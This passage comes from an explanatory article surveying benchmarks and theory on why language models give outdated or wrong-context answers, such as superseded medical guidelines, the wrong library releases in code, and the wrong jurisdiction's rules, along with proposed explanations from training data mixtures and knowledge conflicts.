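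GPT-5 then graded each response separately on whether it reflected the direction of the change, whether it was clinically consistent with the current guidance, and whether it included every clinically important part of the revision. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes, gave clinically correct recommendations 91.6% of the time, and fully incorporated 77.9% of the revisions.

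The 20-point gap between recognition and full incorporation doesn't measure how often responses gave outdated advice, because a response could fall into the gap by leaving out a dosing schedule or a condition on who should receive a treatment. Since 91.6% of Sol's responses were clinically correct, at most 8.4% contradicted the current guidance, and those include errors unrelated to the old version.

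The researchers give a separate figure for retained old content only for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. It fully incorporated 58.5% of the revisions, so 41.5% of its responses were incomplete. But only 5.9% of all responses kept superseded guidance, and 4.5% combined incompatible parts of the old and new versions. These groups can overlap, so between 5.9% and 10.4% of responses had at least one of the two problems, which is at most about a quarter of the number that were incomplete.

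The 5.9% average also includes 541 cases where the new guideline added a recommendation. Those cases left less old advice to repeat, and their rate was 3.0%. Without them, the average rises to about 7%. The rate was nearly 11% when the guideline changed the strength of a recommendation or extended it to more patients.

Omissions can still lead to inapplicable advice. If a revised guideline limits a drug to patients over 65 and the model leaves out the age limit, its recommendation is correct for a 70-year-old but wrong for a 50-year-old. This is the overbroad-rule problem from the legal examples, and it can happen even when the model repeats nothing from the old guideline. ChronoEvo can't show how often such omissions would affect a patient, because the models wrote general recommendations instead of advice for particular people.

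Instructing Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first reduced retained old content in its responses from 5.9% to 4.3%, and mixtures of old and new from 4.5% to 2.7%. Full incorporation of the new evidence barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%, and that difference could be chance. Carrying over old advice and leaving out new details therefore seem to be at least partly separate failures.

GPT-5 helped build and grade the benchmark, so Zeng, Zhan and colleagues had two surgeons check 300 responses. The surgeons judged 144 of them incomplete, and 61 of those clinically wrong. More than half of the incomplete responses were therefore still consistent with current guidance. The sample overrepresented the kinds of revision the researchers most wanted to check, so these proportions don't apply to the whole benchmark.

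### When the answer key is out of date

Medical benchmarks can become outdated too. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on questions that contrast current cancer guidance with the model's own differing answers. Its accuracy at determining the stage of lung cancers under current standards rose from 44.8% to 58.4%, but its score on the lung cancer questions in MedGUIDE, an older benchmark, fell from 32.7% to 23.2%.

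The researchers explain that guidance for this cancer has changed a lot and that MedGUIDE's answers are now largely outdated, so the benchmark scores up-to-date answers as wrong. On a liver cancer section where the guidance hadn't changed, the same training raised the score from 63.1% to 82.1%.

The lung cancer section may also overstate how good some strong models are. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on it and GPT-5.4 scored 82.1%, but if the answer key is as outdated as the researchers believe, many of those points could be for advice that has since been replaced. The models may also have recognized that none of the options was current and picked the closest one, but the scores alone don't show whether they did.

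## How often do models write code for the wrong library version?

Most programs rely on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain and publish in numbered releases. A function's inputs or outputs may change from one release to the next. Software is easier to study than law or medicine in this respect, because researchers can install an old release, look up exactly what it contained, and run a model's code on it.

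### One function in three releases

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has a function called `stats.mode` that finds the most common value in each column of a table. Release 1.8 returns these values as a table with a single row. Release 1.9 added an optional input called `keepdims`, which lets the programmer ask for a plain list instead. Release 1.11 made the plain list the default.

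| Code | SciPy 1.8 | SciPy 1.10 | SciPy 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mode(table)` | One-row table | One-row table, with a warning | Plain list |
| `mode(table, keepdims=False)` | Crash | Plain list | Plain list |

The crash is the least harmful of these outcomes because the programmer notices it at once. The warning in release 1.10 means that the old default is deprecated, so it still works but the maintainers plan to remove it. The change in the top row between 1.8 and 1.11 produces no error message on either release. A program that counts the rows of the result gets 1 on the old release and 3 on the new one.

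To avoid such surprises, many projects pin their dependencies by listing the exact release of each library they need, as in `scipy==1.8.1`. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 such lists from public projects and found that many pins were well behind the latest release, some by several years. A model trained only on the newest release would therefore often write code for the wrong version.

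### Early tests

The first studies counted deprecated functions in model output. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several of their datasets. One, from Chong Wang and others, had 28,125 examples but didn't involve running the code, which limits what it can show because deprecated code may work for years. *GitChameleon* (2024) tested models on 116 problems by running their code.

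*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), the larger successor to *GitChameleon*, contains 328 problems about changes in 26 Python libraries. Each prompt specified a library version, and the researchers ran the model's code on that version. They mostly chose versions released before the models' training ended, so the models had probably encountered the right one. The largest commercial models still solved only about half of the problems, and the best solved 51%.

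Code that fails a test may still run. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini had to draw a chart with release 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. It used the parameter `bw`, which that release had deprecated in favor of two others. The answer failed because the test specifically rejected `bw`. Other failures were probably ordinary programming mistakes, so the success rate doesn't measure how often models confuse releases.

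### Sorting errors by looking them up

Cipollone and colleagues catalogued 29 library releases, ten each of PyTorch and NumPy and nine of SciPy. For each release, they listed the public functions and their parameters, counting a function as present only if it appeared in both the official documentation and the installed library. They called a function stable if it had the same parameters in every release, and evolving if it changed, appeared or disappeared. Evolving functions made up between 33% and 71% of the total, depending on the library.

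The benchmark has about 124,000 items in three tasks. In the first, the model fills in a missing function call in real code from a project that pinned a known release. In the second, it names a function from a description. In the third, called signature recall, it lists all the parameters of a named function in a given release. A program then looks up each answer in the record and puts it in one of four classes:

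- Correct: the answer matches the right function or parameter for that release.
- Invalid: the function exists in that release but isn't the one the code needs. This class doesn't apply to parameters.
- Anachronistic: the function or parameter exists in another release but not in the requested one.
- Unknown: it exists in none of the recorded releases.

For instance, if a model listed `keepdims` as a parameter of `stats.mode` in SciPy 1.8, the answer would be anachronistic, while an invented parameter called `keep_shape` would be unknown. Anachronistic answers are inapplicable content. Unknown ones are mostly fabrication, but not always, because some functions accept parameters they don't list. A lookup assigns the classes, so no human or other model has to judge why an answer was wrong.

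The study also combines its results into a single score. For each release *v*, let *Sᵥ* be a model's score on stable functions and *Eᵥ* its score on evolving ones. Their harmonic mean is:

*Bᵥ* = 2*SᵥEᵥ* ÷ (*Sᵥ* + *Eᵥ*)

This is high only if both scores are high. The final score is the average of *Bᵥ* over releases, minus half the standard deviation of *Eᵥ*, minus half the rate of anachronistic errors on evolving functions. Cipollone and colleagues calculate this for each library and task, then average the results.

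GPT-5.4 ranked first among 13 models with a score of 86.0. It scored 92.0 on stable functions and 86.4 on evolving ones, for a harmonic mean of about 89, then lost 2 points for inconsistency between releases and 1 for anachronistic errors. GPT-5.5 scored 85.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.0, and the weakest model, Qwen3.5 35B, scored 52.6. No model lost more than 1.8 points for anachronistic errors, so the ranking mostly reflects general accuracy.

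The gap between stable and evolving functions was larger for newer releases. For GPT-5.1, it grew from 7.5 points on the oldest PyTorch release to 24.8 on the newest. The gap also grew for models trained after all 29 releases, so it can't be explained only by releases that came out after a model's training. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much code for each release existed by the time of training.

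### Does stating the release help?

In the code-completion task, adding a description of the missing function, without its name, to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Then adding the required library version brought no meaningful gain. On evolving PyTorch functions, this changed accuracy by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1, 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the models answered without reasoning first. When they could reason, the gains were 2.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points.

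Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models are largely "version-oblivious". But adding the release to the prompt isn't equivalent to adding the description. The description helps with the main difficulty of this task, working out which function the code needs, while the release matters only when the right function differs between releases. There were also few version errors for the release to correct. With both in the prompt, GPT-5.4 chose the right function for 86.4% of the evolving PyTorch items, an invalid function for 8.7% and an unknown one for 4.1%. Its anachronistic rate rounded to 0.0%.

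Some answers classed as invalid may still be version errors. The researchers report that models tend to fall back on familiar functions that exist in most releases. Such a function counts as invalid even if the model used it because it had not learned a newer, more suitable one.

### Choosing functions and recalling parameters

Anachronistic answers were similarly rare for other models when they had to choose a function, usually about 1% or less. They were much more common in signature recall, where they generally made up 6–14% of the parameters that models listed for functions whose parameters had changed. The best models sometimes had lower rates, such as GPT-5.4's 3.7% on SciPy.

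Dividing the anachronistic parameters by all the wrong ones gives an estimate of the wrong-context share. For PyTorch:

| Model | Correct (%) | Anachronistic (%) | Unknown (%) | Wrong-context share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.1 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.8 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.3 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 62.2 | 10.8 | 27.0 | 29% |

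For the same five models, the share was 38–47% on NumPy and 20–26% on SciPy. These results are better evidence than the 84% from the medical test of outdated guidelines, because the models had no list of answers to choose from. Some matches could still be lucky guesses. For example, a model that assumed every PyTorch function accepts `device` would sometimes use it with a function that gained it only in a later release, without remembering that release.

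On PyTorch, the stronger models in the table made far fewer unknown errors than the weaker ones, but only somewhat fewer anachronistic ones. As models improve, they seem to stop inventing parameters sooner than they stop mixing up releases. In signature recall, though, unknown parameters outnumbered anachronistic ones for every model and library. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that temporal confusion, rather than fabrication, drives the errors on evolving functions.

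Version confusion is hard to describe with a single error rate because the results differ between tasks. The same model can almost always choose a function from the right release and still regularly get the function's details from the wrong one. The legal equivalent is naming the right statute but giving a time limit from an earlier version of it.

The rate also depends on whether the task lets a model leave out doubtful parameters. Signature recall requires every parameter. When the models instead completed a real call to a named function, they could omit some, and only 0.6–2.6% of the parameters they wrote were anachronistic. The error rate in ordinary code is therefore probably closer to these lower figures, though omitting a parameter can also be a mistake.

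### Running the same task on old and new releases

A function can keep its name and parameters but change what it does. Looking up names can't detect this, but running the code can. Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* with VersionExec, a set of 316 programming tasks that each run in two environments, one with older releases of 13 libraries and one with newer releases. For pandas, the releases are 1.3.5 and 2.0.3.

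They wanted tasks on which the release makes a difference, so they had GPT-5.4 attempt each one and dropped those where its solution passed in both environments. A task that GPT-5.4 failed in both environments would stay in the set even if it was hard for reasons unrelated to the release, so the difference between the two environments is more informative than the overall scores. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved on the first attempt.

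| Model | Old, release not stated | Old, release stated | New, release not stated | New, release stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.7 | 26.5 | 34.8 | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.7 | 28.6 | 36.8 | 36.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.5 | 35.3 | 41.4 | 44.3 |

When the prompt didn't state the library release, all three models scored about 10 points lower on the old releases. Some of that gap was due to the missing information, since stating the release raised scores on old releases by 2 to 4 points, but most of it remained.

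Giving the models the source code of the installed libraries worked better than stating the release, but Kimi-K2.5 still solved only 37.7% of the tasks on the old releases. In one task, GPT-OSS-120B had official documentation in its prompt but still called seaborn's `histplot`, which didn't exist in the old release. When given the source code, it used the older `distplot`, and its code worked.

Without any added information, most failures (413 of 737) came from code that ran but failed a test. These failures could be due to silent changes between releases or to ordinary mistakes, and the counts don't separate the two.

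One of Le-Anh and colleagues' examples of a version error may instead show a model making up a parameter name. The model called a function from the web library w3lib with a parameter named `base_url`, but the installed release expected `baseurl`, so the program crashed. If no other release accepted `base_url`, the model made the name up.

### When old code still works

Wu and colleagues tested for a less serious problem, the use of deprecated functions that still work. They selected 82 tasks where the installed libraries offered both a current function and at least one deprecated alternative. The lenient score counts any solution that passes the tests, while the strict score counts only solutions that avoid deprecated functions.

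Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had a lenient score of 30.5% and a strict score of 22.0%. It produced 25 working solutions, 7 of which used deprecated functions. Its scores were higher, at 64.6% and 42.7%, when it had to adapt existing code to a different environment, but a similar share of the working solutions (18 of 53) used deprecated functions. These counts are small and come from one weak model, so they give little indication of how often current models do this.

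The lenient score is the relevant one here because code that works on the installed release is applicable. The strict score is more useful for predicting problems at the next upgrade, so it doesn't matter for a project that has permanently pinned its library versions.

The full benchmark covers 36 libraries and 601 combinations of releases. GPT-4.1-mini solved 27.8% of its generation tasks on the first attempt, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 23.9%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.4% on HumanEval+, a standard test of short functions that doesn't specify an environment. Some of the difference must come from the benchmark's tasks being harder, so the need to work with particular releases can't explain all of it.

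### Which releases do models choose?

In all of these tests, the researchers decided which library version was correct. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied which versions models choose themselves in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and asked for the version of each library without suggesting one. When the models had to write the version next to the line that loads a library, they did so for 27–95% of the libraries.

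The models chose very similar releases. For `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, three quarters of the answers gave release 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. The median release was also old, having come out 9 to 31 months before the end of the training data, depending on the model.

These look like default variants, and they help explain the VersionExec results. The newer environment in that test also uses `requests` 2.31.0, so it is close to what models already assume. Models may have done worse on the older environment because it was further from their defaults, and they might also do worse on 2026 releases.

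About 11% of the release numbers didn't exist. Several models gave `opencv-python` 4.8.0, for example, but the real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74. These are fabrications, and trying to install one fails immediately.

Real releases often failed too, because of the Python version they were installed on. Python 3.12 removed a component called `distutils`, which many older libraries need during installation. Wang and colleagues checked the models' existing code for a set of benchmark tasks under several Python releases. A task passed if its libraries installed together and an automatic check found no misuse of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 90.8% of the tasks on Python 3.10 and 34.2% on Python 3.12. Only the Python release had changed, so most of the answers that failed on 3.12 were inapplicable content in the strict sense. Nine of the ten models did worse on 3.12. GPT-5.4 was the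 exception, but its pass rate fell from 78.7% to 27.8% on Python 3.14.

Supplying suitable release numbers in the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on tests that run the code from 7.3% to 45.9%. GPT-5.4 had mostly chosen working releases on its own, and its score fell slightly, from 48.6% to 46.7%. Most of the failures here happened during installation, and a working release number fixes those even if the model writes the same code. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that stating the release barely helps in code completion.

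Agents can look up the latest release instead of relying on memory. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two coding agents 60 tasks that didn't mention libraries, and ran each task three times. They called a choice stale if it ruled out the latest release. Among the runs that added the expected library, Claude Opus 5.5 made a stale choice in 42 of 146 (29%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%).

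Whether the agents chose stale versions depended almost entirely on the type of project. Neither agent ever made a stale choice for Python or JavaScript libraries, mostly because the installation commands they used pick the latest release automatically. GitHub Actions, a system for automating work on code, has no such command, and both agents chose stale versions in every run. Both wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the average rates of stale choices drop to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

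In Java projects, Opus looked up the latest release in 24 of 30 runs and made 6 stale choices, while DeepSeek looked it up in 14 runs and made 19 stale choices. Having and using a way to check the latest release seems to matter more than what the model learned in training.

A stale choice isn't necessarily wrong, since both agents sometimes picked an older release on purpose because another part of the project required it. Sharma and colleagues focus mainly on security, because old releases can have known vulnerabilities, and their figures don't measure how often the code failed to work.

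### Does running the tests solve the problem?

Coding agents usually run their code and try to fix whatever fails, which helps a lot with version errors that cause a crash. When Misra and colleagues showed models the error from a short test and let them try again, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on a separate set of hidden tests rose from 44% to 68%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 49% to 66%. Agents that could run code also did much better than agents that could only search the web. These models are old, and today's agents would probably correct more of their mistakes.

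But an agent can only react to an error it sees. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model unaware of a change will often write code that still runs, so it has no reason to consult the documentation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch completions and stated the required release in every prompt, but the model never used the tool. These were single completions, and a model may search more readily when it works on a whole project.

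An agent can also search for the wrong thing. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a project pinned to old releases of the web framework Django. One agent assumed that a setting from a newer Django applied and searched for evidence about it without first checking which release was installed, though that information was available in the project's own files. Its fix didn't match how the old release defines the function.

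Tests also have to run on the release that the finished program will use. Suppose an agent works on a machine with SciPy 1.11, while the company's server still has 1.8. The agent writes `mode(table, keepdims=False)`. Every test passes on 1.11, but the program crashes on the server.

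## How does training produce inapplicable content?

A Python file that calls `mode(table)` usually doesn't state which release of SciPy it needs. That information is in a separate list, if the project has one. Much legal and medical text also omits where or when it applies. A page of advice for tenants may not name the country, because its readers already know where they live, and an old guideline can't mention the edition that later replaced it. Cipollone and colleagues point out that training compresses code from many releases into a single set of weights, with no explicit mechanism for keeping the releases apart.

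### One answer from many contexts

In pre-training, a model sees part of a document and predicts the next word. Suppose one page says "You must file the notice of appeal within 30 days". Training adjusts the weights so that "30" becomes slightly more likely after similar text. Another page has the same sentence with "60 days", because it is about lawsuits against federal agencies. If the text before the number doesn't distinguish the two pages, the model predicts best by dividing the probability between 30 and 60 according to how often each follows such text.

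For a question *q*, an answer *a* and governing contexts *k*, this gives:

*P(a | q)* = Σₖ *P(k | q)* × *P(a | q, k)*

*P(k | q)* is the probability that a question like *q* belongs to context *k*, and *P(a | q, k)* is the probability of answer *a* within that context. The following example uses invented shares but the real deadlines for appeals in US federal courts. The user asks only, "How long do I have to appeal?"

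| Governing context | Share of the training text | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Civil case between private parties | 70% | 30 days |
| Criminal case, appeal by the defendant | 20% | 14 days |
| Civil case with a federal agency | 10% | 60 days |

If every text gives the right deadline for its own context, the probability of "30 days" is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.7. The formula averages probabilities, not deadlines, so the model doesn't produce a compromise such as 38 days. Every answer it can give is correct in some context, so its mistakes here are inapplicable content rather than fabrication.

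The software that picks words from these probabilities can make the most common answer even more likely. When temperature, a common setting, is 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises "30 days" from 70% to 91%. If it always picks the most likely answer, the other two deadlines never appear.

A model can favor an answer that applies in several less common contexts over one that applies only in the most common context. Suppose 40% of the text about returning a tenant's deposit concerns California, where landlords have 21 days, and the other 60% is divided equally among six states that all allow 30 days. The model would favor "30 days", even though California has four times as much text as any of the other states. This fits Cipollone and colleagues' finding that models fall back on familiar functions that exist in most releases, since text about each of those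 releases makes such a function more likely.

The formula is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any way of dividing text into contexts and doesn't show that a model represents contexts internally. The substantive claim is that the mix of training text largely determines each context's weight.

### When the prompt states the context

The simplest reason for a stated context to have no effect is that it isn't in the model's input. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrate this with a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Its input is only "out of" in both cases, so the probability it gives "her", *x*, is the same after both sentences, and so is the probability it gives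 "his", *y*. Its average error is ((1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)) ÷ 2. Since *x* and *y* can't add up to more than 1, it is wrong at least half the time.

Current models can process thousands of words at once, so the deciding fact is usually in the text they are given, but it can still have too little effect on the output. Suppose the user now mentions a civil judgment and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The civil judgment rules out the criminal deadline and leaves odds of 7 to 1 in favor of a private case over an agency case. The department's name should rule out the 30-day period too, but a model may have learned only a loose association between the name and agency cases, because general guides for veterans also mention the department and give the usual 30 days. If the name multiplies the odds of an agency case by five, the odds become 7 to 5, and "30 days" is still the more likely output,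 at 58%.

A reminder to check whether a special deadline applies to the government might multiply the odds by another four. They would then be 7 to 20, and "60 days" would win with 74%. The reminder adds no information about the deadline itself. It only changes how much the model relies on something it had already learned. (These factors are invented as well.)

Research on "knowledge overshadowing" supports this account. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that when a question contains several conditions, some outweigh others. Errors became more common as the imbalance in popularity between conditions grew and as the description of the dominant condition got longer. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports a log-linear relationship, which would mean that raising the imbalance from 10-to-1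 to 100-to-1 adds about as many errors as raising it from 1-to-1 to 10-to-1. If the effect of length carries over to legal questions, a user who describes an ordinary civil dispute at length and names the department once may get a worse answer than one who writes a single sentence.

### Three causes and how to tell them apart

Inapplicable content can have at least three causes, which affect the terms of the formula differently. If the prompt doesn't specify which context applies, *P(k | q)* is correctly spread over several contexts. If the model favors the default over a variant it has learned, *P(k | q)* is still spread out even though the prompt specifies the context. If the model never learned the right variant, *P(a | q, k)* is wrong even for the right context.

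Adding information to the prompt in steps can separate the causes. The reminder in this table is an instruction to check which rule applies, but it doesn't include the rule.

| Cause | Deciding fact stated | Reminder added | Text of the right variant added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt lacked the deciding fact | Right | Right | Right |
| The default outweighed the right variant | Wrong | Right | Right |
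| The model never learned the right variant | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The order matters because supplying the right text also reveals the context. The middle step is the least reliable because a reminder may not override a strong default, and the result then looks like missing knowledge. Asking the model directly for the rule provides a second check.

The main cause seems to differ between fields. In Chinese civil law, the default is probably the main problem, because hints often helped a lot. In a striking example from *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, a hint that explained retroactivity but supplied none of the old provisions raised the score of the thinking version of Qwen3-80B on old-law cases from 0.028 to 0.512. Missing knowledge seems more important for non-US brain-scan guidelines, where attaching the text helped far more than naming the guideline.

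Missing knowledge also seems a likely cause of errors about library releases, where stating the version made almost no difference. Cipollone and colleagues repeated their PyTorch tests on three models with reasoning turned on. Scores rose, but the gap between stable and changing functions still widened at the same rate in newer releases. They suggest that the version number makes a model try to adjust its answer without the details it needs.

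A model may also learn a fact without firmly learning its date. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) gives examples of correct answers with wrong dates. In one, a model correctly answered that Cheoyongmu, a Korean dance, is on UNESCO's heritage list, but got the date of the listing wrong. If asked for the rule in force in a particular year, the same model could give a real rule from a different year. That case falls between the last two rows of the table, because the model has learned the variant but not when it applies.

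### The right kind of answer with the wrong details

A model that lacks the right variant often answers anyway, and experiments on a related error suggest how it may construct an answer. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed an irrelevant sentence before a factual question. Llama-3 completed "The original language of A Secret was" with "French", but when a sentence about the Honda Civic came first, it answered "Japanese".

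Researchers hypothesize that the model identifies the type of answer a question needs, then fills it in with a detail from the prompt. For example, if the question asks for a language and the prompt mentions Honda, the model may answer "Japanese" because Honda is a Japanese company. They tested this with about 27,600 questions and 3,900 irrelevant sentences per question. The 8-billion-weight Llama-3's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but 38.3% of its answers changed. Many of its answers were already wrong, so replacing them with other wrong answers didn't affect the score.

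Cheng and colleagues then checked 500 answers that had entered a model's top three only because of the irrelevant sentence. Of these, 84.4% belonged to the right class, 81.6% used an identifiable detail from the sentence, and 71.0% did both.

They also looked inside the models, which process text in a series of layers. General words such as "languages" scored highest in the earlier layers, and the names of specific languages overtook them later. One pathway carried information from the question and another carried it from the irrelevant sentence. Both were active whichever answer the model gave, and they competed mainly in layers 17 to 24.

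To test whether the pathway from the irrelevant sentence caused the errors, the researchers blocked it at two layers in 1,000 cases where the model had based its answer on that sentence. The model switched to an answer based on the question in 465 cases. The probability of the misleading answer fell by an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 when they intervened at two random layers. The error was about as common in a 70-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't remove it.

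This is an analogy to inapplicable content, not a direct test of it. "Japanese" is wrong for that film in every context, the models had no post-training, and few users put a sentence about cars before a question about cinema. But the same process could produce a real rule from the wrong place if the class were "Medicaid limit for infants" and the detail came from another state. The shared word "New" may have contributed when GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit for New Mexico, but this is a guess.

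### When the prompt and the weights disagree

A larger body of research studies "knowledge conflicts". *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds:

- Between the prompt and the weights. A hospital's prompt contains the 2026 guideline, but the model learned the 2022 one.
- Within the prompt. Retrieval supplies the rules of two neighboring states.
- Within the weights. The model has learned two incompatible answers, and which one it gives depends on how the user words the question.

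The term "conflict" is slightly misleading for inapplicable content. The 30-day and 60-day deadlines are each correct in their own context, and the model has to determine which one applies. Many conflict experiments instead give the model a true statement and a false one, so success in them may not mean that a model can choose between two true statements.

Neither the prompt nor what a model learned in training reliably determines its output. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore supplied text, which can conflict with what they learned in training. But the models given another region's BMJ guidance followed it when ignoring it would have been better.

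Early work found that when a prompt conflicts with a model's stored knowledge, some attention heads (the components that carry information from one word to another) push the model toward the prompt, while others push it toward the stored knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that a later study found heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore unlikely to make a model consistently follow either source.

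*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 5,781 examples for studying conflicts within the prompt. It covers six types of conflict, including differences in time, misinformation and ambiguity. Seven models fell short at resolving the conflicts, although the researchers found signs that the models had detected the conflicts internally. Su and Cardie's results on ambiguous questions were similar.

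### Telling a model what year it is

Putting the date in the prompt may not fully stop a model from applying the law of the wrong year. Recent work suggests that a model can have two separate notions of the present, and that a date in the prompt changes mainly one of them. *Set the Clock* (2024) is an earlier paper on the general aim of getting models to answer for the right time, which researchers call temporal alignment.

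van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the current year in two ways. One was to ask for it. The other was to have the model continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there", and to find the first year at which "is", "are" and "will" became more likely than "was" and "were". They call this the associative current year. In 13 models without post-training, it was on average within 10 months of the end of the training data.

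They then added a system prompt that stated a different year. The table shows some of the results for OLMo2-1B, a small model they had fine-tuned to use such prompts.

| Year in the system prompt | Year the model stated | Year implied by its verb tenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 |

Over 351 target years, the stated year matched the prompt 94.6% of the time, while the year implied by the verb tenses matched 1.7% of the time. Some larger models did better. With Qwen3.5-27B, the stated year was always right, and the verb tenses matched in 53.3% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested.

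Further training didn't solve the problem. After fine-tuning on data with every year shifted, the models' stated year moved with the data, but the tense-based year reached the target in only one of the eight. Editing the weights directly could change either year, but no edit changed both.

The stated year seems to come mainly from post-training. Before post-training, OLMo2-1B's answers to ten versions of the question varied widely and averaged 2011. Afterward, it answered 2023 every time.

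A chatbot that correctly states today's date may therefore still treat an earlier year as the present when it chooses a rule. The study doesn't test this, because its task, choosing between "was" and "will", requires no knowledge of law or medicine. The researchers also tried two ways of inferring from factual questions which year a model treats as the present, but neither gave a clear answer. Still, the study's results fit GPT-5's poor score on medical questions that named an earlier year.

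### Why is the default sometimes new and sometimes old?

Models tended to use China's new Civil Code rather than the statutes it replaced, and current medical guidelines rather than earlier editions. But they often used software library releases that were one to three years old. A general tendency to use new or old material can't explain both patterns.

Most likely, the default depends on how much training text supports each variant, and text about a new variant accumulates faster for some changes than for others. Suppose writers produce 100 documents a year about a law for ten years. A new law then replaces it, and a developer trains a model four years later. If writers cover the new law at the same rate, the training data contains 1,000 documents about the old law and 400 about the new one, so the model defaults to the old law. If the reform is important enough to triple the rate, there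 are 1,200 documents about the new law, and it becomes the default.

A major new legal code probably prompts new textbooks, commentaries and court decisions. Later documents also tend to describe the old statutes as "former" or "repealed", which helps a model learn not to treat them as current. But when a new version of software is released, existing code stays online unchanged, and developers keep writing code for old releases because many projects pin them.

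The order of training matters as well as raw counts. Developers trained OLMo2 on a large general collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the current year implied by the models' verb tenses rose between these stages, from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Yet the year mentioned most often in the training text was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. The models' tenses closely followed how writers in the latest data used tenses with each year. A modest amount of recent text late in training might therefore also change which law or guideline a model gives by default, though these experiments didn't test that.

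If this account is right, models trained within a year or so after a reform should tend to apply the old rule, while models trained several years later should tend to apply the new one. Testing several generations of models on the same reform would show whether this happens. The account could also explain the preference for US guidelines, though confirming that would require access to the training data.

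### How far does the theory of hallucination reach?

Kalai and colleagues' paper is a widely discussed explanation of hallucination. Its argument about pre-training applies to inapplicable content only in part.

The theory does count inapplicable content as an error. For each prompt, it divides plausible responses into valid ones and errors, so "her mind" can be valid after one sentence and an error after another. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, had no prompts. According to *Innovation* (2026), a fact in that version is anything that belongs to the distribution of documents the training data comes from. "You have 30 days to appeal" would then be a fact no matter who asked.

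The theory also predicts errors on facts that are too rare to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A small state's income limits could be similarly rare, which helps explain why a model may never learn the right variant. But the result assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to each other. It predicts how often a model will be wrong, but doesn't explain why its wrong answers should match another state's limit.

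The more general result compares producing answers with judging them. If a model can't distinguish valid answers from wrong ones, it will produce wrong ones, at a rate of at least:

2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the items are valid answers and half are wrong answers chosen at random. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data, and is usually small after pre-training. (With several prompts, the fraction uses the largest number of valid answers and the smallest number of wrong ones.)

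This guarantee can be trivial for inapplicable content. Suppose the answer to the veteran's question can be any number of days from 1 to 365, and only one is right. A model gives the wrong answer "30 days" with probability 95% and the right answer "60 days" with probability 5%. The theory counts an answer as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1 in 364, so both of these answers are accepted and the other 363 are rejected. The misclassification rate is then 1 in 728, and δ is zero. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is therefore twice 1/728, minus 1/364, which is zero, even though the model is wrong 95% of the time.

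The model in this example is very good at ruling out wrong answers in general but fails to rule out one plausible one. The theory is more informative when the only wrong answers are other real variants, as with "her mind" and "his mind", because no easy wrong answers inflate the model's performance.

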